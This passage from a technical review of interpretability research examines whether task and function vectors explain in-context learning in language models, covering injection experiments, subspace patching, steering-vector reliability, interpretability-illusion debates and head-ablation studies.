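| English to French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
| English to Italian | 78 | 74 | 47 | 70 |
| English to Spanish | 88 | 75 | 43 | 64 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Present to past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Present to past participle | 82 | 65 | 33 | 55 |
| Singular to plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |

The vector fails on all but two of the mixed tasks, although the model also does poorly on several of them with the demonstrations in its prompt. On letter case, the model often gave the right letter in the wrong case when using the vector. The theory allows for both exceptions: copying letters, where the vector scored 98% against 100% with demonstrations, and antonyms, where it scored 73% against 83%.

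These failures fit the conjecture, but they also have a simpler explanation. The saved state comes from a prompt that has its own query. If that query is "D", the model's next step is to write a lowercase letter, and the state may encode only that step. It would then work for uppercase queries and fail for lowercase ones, which would cut accuracy to about half of what the vector achieves in one direction. In seven of the eight rows, the mixed score is within ten points of that half. If this explanation is right, a constant vector fails on a mixed task because the shift depends on the kind of query, not because of rank.

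Taken literally, the rank-1 limit is also too strict. The vectors for the 26 capital letters presumably don't lie on a single line, so a rank-1 matrix couldn't capitalise the alphabet, yet the task vector capitalises letters with 91% accuracy. A rank-1 matrix couldn't copy 26 letters either, because the proof allows copying for only one pair at a time. A trained language model can already capitalise, so the vector only has to indicate the task. The linear network has no stored mappings and has to build each one from the prompt.

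Another result makes it hard to treat the vector as an ordinary demonstration. In the small linear networks, an injected vector did about as well as one demonstration, but Dong and colleagues tested this only on tasks of rank 1. In Llama 13B, the vector did much better than one real demonstration on changing word forms (85% against 56%) and on translation (74% against 58%), and about equally well on factual knowledge (69% against 70%). This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a combination of ten examples may be less ambiguous than any one of them, but it does mean that the vector carries more information about the task than a typical demonstration.

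If one vector holds too little, several should do better, and Dong and colleagues found a small improvement. They kept some demonstrations in the prompt and overwrote the state of every arrow instead of only the last, using a vector from a different prompt for each. This raised Llama 13B's accuracy on the mixed tasks from 60.4% to 61.8% with one demonstration and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four. Over all 33 tasks, the gain with four demonstrations was one point. Adding one real demonstration to the prompt, by comparison, had raised the single vector's score on the mixed tasks by about ten points. Dong and colleagues say the gain from several vectors is small because only the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt, a restriction that their linear networks don't have.

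They acknowledge that the linear analysis may not capture real models. The weighted sum is probably the part that transfers best, since *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* independently found one in models with softmax attention and MLPs. That paper also derives such a sum from a simple theory with a fixed list of possible tasks, where attention favours the examples that best identify the task. The sum can therefore arise without regression, and it doesn't imply the rank-1 limit.

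### Answers with several parts

Most of these experiments use tasks with one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested a far wider range of tasks. They took 3,096 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample answers, and had Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each. In every test, they ran Llama 3 8B on a prompt with seven demonstrations and saved the last token's state. They then ran it on a new input alone, replacing the last token's state with the saved one. A language model scored the output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

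On a random 1,000 of the tasks, the vectors worked best at about layer 15 of 32. The peak was clear for tasks that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", while "edit" and "describe" tasks scored much the same at every layer. Even at the best layer, the average mark for correctness was below 3. Marks for format were higher, so the vector often led the model to give the right kind of answer but with incorrect content.

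The vector could make the model translate a sentence into French, put it in the imperative, or assign a headline to one of four topics. It failed on sorting "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type and on labeling the part of speech of every word in a sentence. The model could do both tasks with demonstrations, but with the vector it mostly repeated the input. Length alone isn't the obstacle, since the vector worked for translating a whole sentence. Once a translation has begun in French, the model can tell from the words already written how to continue, but a list of labels requires a new decision for each item. The failures of function vectors on reversing and deduplicating strings of letters may have a similar cause.

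Tikhonov and colleagues had the model read a car advertisement and write out the car's colour, city and model in a fixed JSON format. They recorded the probability of the right token at six points, averaged over 100 cases. In one condition, they injected the usual vector at the arrow. In another, they replaced the state at each of the six points with the state from the matching point in the last demonstration.

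| Token to predict | No injection | Vector at the arrow | Matching state at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow made almost no difference, but the matching states helped at every point. A state saved just before "green" in the demonstration led the model to write "red" for a red car, so it must have carried something like "give the colour here" rather than the old answer. In one example, Tikhonov and colleagues also tried every saved state at every position, and the arrow's state never produced the right next token.

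They conclude that a complex task uses several vectors, one for each subtask. The evidence from the JSON task is good, but it covers only one artificial task and one model. That task is also a sequence of steps, so the model needs a different vector at each token because it does something different there. Kwon and colleagues' map for school arithmetic had the same problem. A task with two parts can still fit into one vector if both parts affect the same word. For instance, Todd and colleagues combined function vectors into one that makes the model name the capital of the last country in a list.

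### A subspace instead of a vector

A task could also need several directions at a single token. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that what demonstrations convey about a task lies in a small subspace, a set of directions that the model can combine in any proportion. They used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt.

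In Llama 3 8B, they took the last token's state after layer 30 of 32 and looked for the directions along which it varies together with the right answer. They represented the answer by its first token's row in the unembedding. In a representative run, 73 of the 4,096 directions accounted for 98% of this joint variation. They then ran the model on demonstrations with shuffled answers and replaced only the part of the state that lies in those 73 directions, with the values from a run on correct demonstrations:

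new state = h_shuffled + P(h_correct − h_shuffled),

where P keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, which is 78.8% of the way to the 66.0% the model scored with correct demonstrations. Replacing the other 4,023 directions had no effect. Qwen2.5 7B gave a similar result with 45 directions.

But both runs have the same query, and by layer 30 the state from the correct run already contains much of the answer. Tang and colleagues also chose the subspace to match the answers' unembedding vectors. The edit may therefore transfer the word "Paris" rather than the instruction to name a capital. A better test of whether the subspace carries the task would take the correct state from a run with a different query, as Hendel and colleagues did with "Plum".

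Tang and colleagues' procedure seems to count the directions the model uses to distinguish answers as well as tasks. They repeated it on a task where the model only had to infer whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. One direction is enough to distinguish two languages, but the procedure selected 92. The 73 directions it selected for the 34 relations therefore may not be evidence that a relation needs more than one constant shift, even though one shift per relation would span at most 34 directions.

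In another experiment, Tang and colleagues subtracted each query's zero-shot state from its state with demonstrations, split the difference into the part inside the 73 directions and the part outside, and added each part separately to the zero-shot run. As the number of demonstrations grew from 1 to 12, accuracy rose from 51% to about 66% with the part inside, from 39% to 58% with the part outside, and from 55% to 75% when the model was given the demonstrations themselves. So the part outside is also relevant, even though replacing it had no effect in the first experiment. Each query received its own shift, so the experiment doesn't test whether one shift would work for all of them.

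They come closer to answering that question by measuring how the shifts group together. They computed shifts for five relations, each in three prompt formats, and scored the grouping on a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The full shifts grouped by relation (0.11) no better than by format (0.13). Inside the subspace, the score was 0.41 for relation and about zero for format. Discarding the directions that reflect the prompt's layout can therefore make the shifts within a task look much more uniform. The groups are still loose at 0.41, though, and some of the grouping may come from the answers, since names of capital cities resemble one another more than they resemble names of languages.

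## What does a successful injection prove?

If a model performs a task after someone adds a vector to its hidden state, the vector was enough to make the model perform the task in that setting, but this doesn't show that demonstrations add the same vector. Putting "Name the colour of this food" before the query would also make many models perform the task, and that wouldn't show that demonstrations work by inserting that sentence. It would be more plausible that demonstrations add the vector if injection worked in nearly every model, but it doesn't.

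### Retesting on 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested function vectors and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with the vector and no demonstrations to accuracy with five demonstrations and no vector. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector reached a given share of the five-demonstration accuracy.

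| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The default function vectors use 2 or 16 heads in smaller models and 2 or 64 in larger ones, at their natural strength. For the searched settings, Da Silva and colleagues tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. All three rows use the best layer for each combination, so even the default results depend on some searching.

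These figures overstate the vectors' effect because they are shares of the accuracy with demonstrations rather than of the gain from them. If a model scores 30% on the bare query and 60% with five demonstrations, a vector that does nothing still reaches half the accuracy with demonstrations. The search also covers up to 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and Da Silva and colleagues don't describe using separate words to choose among them. They tested function vectors on 50 word pairs per task, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of 7 points, so the best of many settings will look better than it is.

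In many models, function vectors did badly at translating out of English. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but the best layer varied widely. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between these results and the models' architecture, such as the number of heads or the type of attention.

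The number of heads needed also varied. For capitals, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were nearly enough, whereas in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3 the vector had little effect with fewer than 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a small set of heads carries the task, but it isn't evidence against an offset, since an offset could come from any number of heads.

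The failures are weak evidence against a constant shift, because neither method adds the average shift. But they show that the early successes in GPT-J and a few other models don't generalise well.

### Why a vector helps some inputs and not others

Research on steering vectors, which push a model towards a behaviour or an answer, helps explain when adding a vector to hidden states works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states for examples that show a behaviour and its hidden states for examples that don't. Earlier researchers had found that such vectors work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on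 some inputs.

Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states were well separated along the average difference. Researchers use the cosine to measure the same kind of agreement when they test how constant the shift from demonstrations is. For these behaviours, then, adding a fixed vector works best where the real difference is close to fixed. Braun concludes that a single linear direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

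In another experiment, Braun used seven types of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. They may share a component that produces most of the effect. Even so, if several different vectors produce the same behaviour, the success of one can't show that the model normally uses it.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict in advance when adding a steering vector would work. The main test used five models and 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as continents. For each concept, Billa took the average hidden state for prompts with the target answer, subtracted the average for prompts with the other answer, and added the difference to the hidden states of the second group. To predict success, Billa applied the unembedding directly to intermediate states and measured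 how often it gave the right answer. The highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how much the vector could raise the target answer's probability.

Whether the injection worked depended as much on the layer as on the concept. After layer 15 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could recover the right answer from more than 70% of the states in each of five broader sets of questions, but the unembedding alone never could. Adding the difference d to the hidden state h at the middle layers had almost no effect. Billa explains this by approximating the scores for h + d as the scores for h plus the scores for d. Under this approximation, d helps only if the unembedding already maps it to the target answer.

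This need not contradict Nadaf, whose early vectors often worked even though the unembedding turned them into unrelated fragments. Billa's vector pushes every prompt towards one particular answer, such as "Paris", while Nadaf's has to indicate a task, which the later layers then use to find the answer. Billa's results support an additive account of pushing a known answer near the output, but they don't show that an early task vector can't work.

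### A pathway the model does not normally use

An edit that reliably changes a model's output can still mislead researchers about how the model works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. The network therefore copies its input, and it does so entirely through the third unit, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

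Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, then patch from the second run into the first along the direction (1,1,0), replacing only the part of the hidden state that lies along that direction. The state changes from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This doesn't show that the patch has located where the network stores its input, because the third unit still holds 1. The patch detected the difference between the inputs in the first unit and changed the output through the second, although the network itself never connects those two units.

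Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, so the right name is "Mary". The researchers searched the hidden units of one MLP for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had come in the opposite order. Patching along it reduced the score gap between the names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all the hidden units at once made the gap 8% larger. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that the MLP had learned anything about the order of the names.

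In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They argue that these results are facts about how networks represent information and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They also apply the test of removing the ignored part to the small network's third unit, which both sides accept as the real carrier of the input. With the ignored part removed, that direction moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject it.

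This figure holds only if the remaining part keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as an ordinary patch along a direction requires, gives an output of 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1,1,0), so it can't distinguish the two in this network. The reply is therefore right that the test isn't decisive by itself.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The score gap can mislead because it halves if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to this task, so one that consistently removes half the gap is important. Under either interpretation, the patch doesn't show that the MLP carries the order of the names.

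The two sides agree more about the hidden state. Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that changed the predicted name 74.8% of the time. It kept most of its effect when they removed the part that doesn't affect the most relevant later heads. Wu and colleagues got about 70%. Because the hidden state is a running total, no signal from an earlier component can bypass the edit. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the hidden state, which is what most task-vector experiments edit.

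Another weakness of injection is that it can create values that never occur in a normal run. In the small network, adding (0,2,0) to the state for an input of 1 also gives an output of 5, although no input changes the second unit. Gröger and colleagues' trained shift, which was almost at right angles to the average shift from demonstrations, may work similarly.

### When optimised vectors beat extracted ones

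A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected heads with equal weight. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, instead give every head its own weight and add a separate vector at each layer:

v_l = ω_l1 ā_l1 + ω_l2 ā_l2 + ... + ω_lJ ā_lJ,

where ā_lj is the average output of head j in layer l on the task. For GPT-J, that makes 448 weights. For each task, they trained the weights by gradient descent to make the model give correct answers to prompts whose demonstrations had shuffled answers.

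This method had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 language tasks with and without demonstrations in the prompt. Without demonstrations, it scored 53.5% on antonyms, compared with 35.2% for the function vector, and 53.5% on English-to-French translation, compared with 23.4%. It scored only 16.0% on naming an athlete's sport, though this was still higher than the function vector's 2.7%.

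Every ā_lj is an average of real head outputs, but the learned weights don't combine them as the model does. When a model reads demonstrations, it adds each head's output once, whereas the learned weights could take any value and ended up between −3 and 3. A negative weight subtracts what the head would have added. Saglam and colleagues hoped to approximate the weights the model implicitly uses, but they found no meaningful pattern in the learned ones. We can infer little from their range either, because the weights started as random draws from a standard normal distribution, which mostly lie between −3 and 3.

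Higher accuracy can therefore be evidence against a vector as a description of in-context learning. If the goal is to reproduce the effect of demonstrations, a vector fails by outperforming them as well as by underperforming them. The same doubt applies to the learned task vectors of Yang and colleagues, which outperform eight demonstrations.

Saglam and colleagues offer some evidence about internal states in small transformers trained on regression problems. They disrupted in-context learning by using prompts longer than those in training, then measured how far the distribution of final hidden states had moved from that of a working model. For linear regression, the divergence was 1.10 without a vector, 0.65 with a function vector and 0.30 with the learned vector. This shows that the learned vector brings the states as a group closer to normal, but not that each query gets the right state.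 If two queries swapped their final states, the distribution would be unchanged but the model would give each one the other's answer.

### What disabling heads can show

Injection also can't show whether a model relies on the vector when demonstrations are available. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this by disabling heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They identified function-vector heads by using Todd and colleagues' method on 26 tasks. They identified induction heads by repeating a random sequence of 50 tokens and measuring how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the one that followed its first occurrence.

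They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, by replacing each head's output with its average over their set of tasks. They measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, using 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each for every task. Disabling function-vector heads generally reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two had similar effects.

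Heads that score fairly high on both measures complicate the comparison. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, but the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Disabling many induction heads therefore disables some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads. When they spared the top induction heads instead, disabling function-vector heads still did a lot of damage.

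Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, instead emphasize the role of induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Disabling a small share of these heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32% and removed most of the benefit of demonstrations on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to the overlap between the two kinds of head. The choice of tasks may also matter, because a model can name a capital from memory once it knows the task, but it has to look back at the prompt to continue an arbitrary pattern or use invented labels, as in the circuit that Gao and Gao traced.

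One of Yin and Steinhardt's models shows why injection should be paired with removal. When they added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, most models recovered much of their normal accuracy, but Pythia 2.8B didn't. Disabling its function-vector heads still harmed its performance. These heads seem to be necessary but their average output insufficient, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's AND gate. The injection result alone might have led researchers to conclude that the heads were unimportant.

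Disabling heads still doesn't test whether their contribution is constant, because Yin and Steinhardt's replacement removes both task-specific and query-specific information. A sharper test would replace each head's output with its average over other queries of the same task. If accuracy stayed about the same, a fixed output from those heads would be enough to perform the task while the rest of the model ran normally.

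Disabling heads one at a time can also understate their importance. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the example of an MLP that uses two heads but works reasonably well with either one.

### Controls for a convincing test

To support the offset hypothesis, an experimenter would add the average shift to new queries at its measured length, and include several controls:

- Random vectors of equal length show whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Yin and Steinhardt also built vectors from the outputs of randomly chosen heads. This is a stricter comparison because such vectors resemble what the model normally adds to its hidden state.
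- Prompts of matching length, with random text or shuffled answers in place of the demonstrations, keep the effect of a longer prompt out of the average shift.
- The layer and strength should stay fixed during testing. An experimenter can choose the layer on separate queries or, better, on separate tasks. The hypothesis itself sets the strength to 1, so a vector that works only at eight times its measured length is evidence for a useful direction and not for a constant shift.
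- The test should count all queries, as Saglam and colleagues do, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations. If the vector produces correct answers where the demonstrations fail, it is doing something different from them. Testing only on queries that the demonstrations get right hides this.
- The comparison should cover the full next-token distribution, for instance with the divergence that Kwon and colleagues use. Suppose that for "Corn" the demonstrations lead to "Yellow" with a probability of 60% and "Gold" with 30%, while the vector leads to "Yellow" with 99%. Both answers count as correct, but the vector has not reproduced the effect of the demonstrations.
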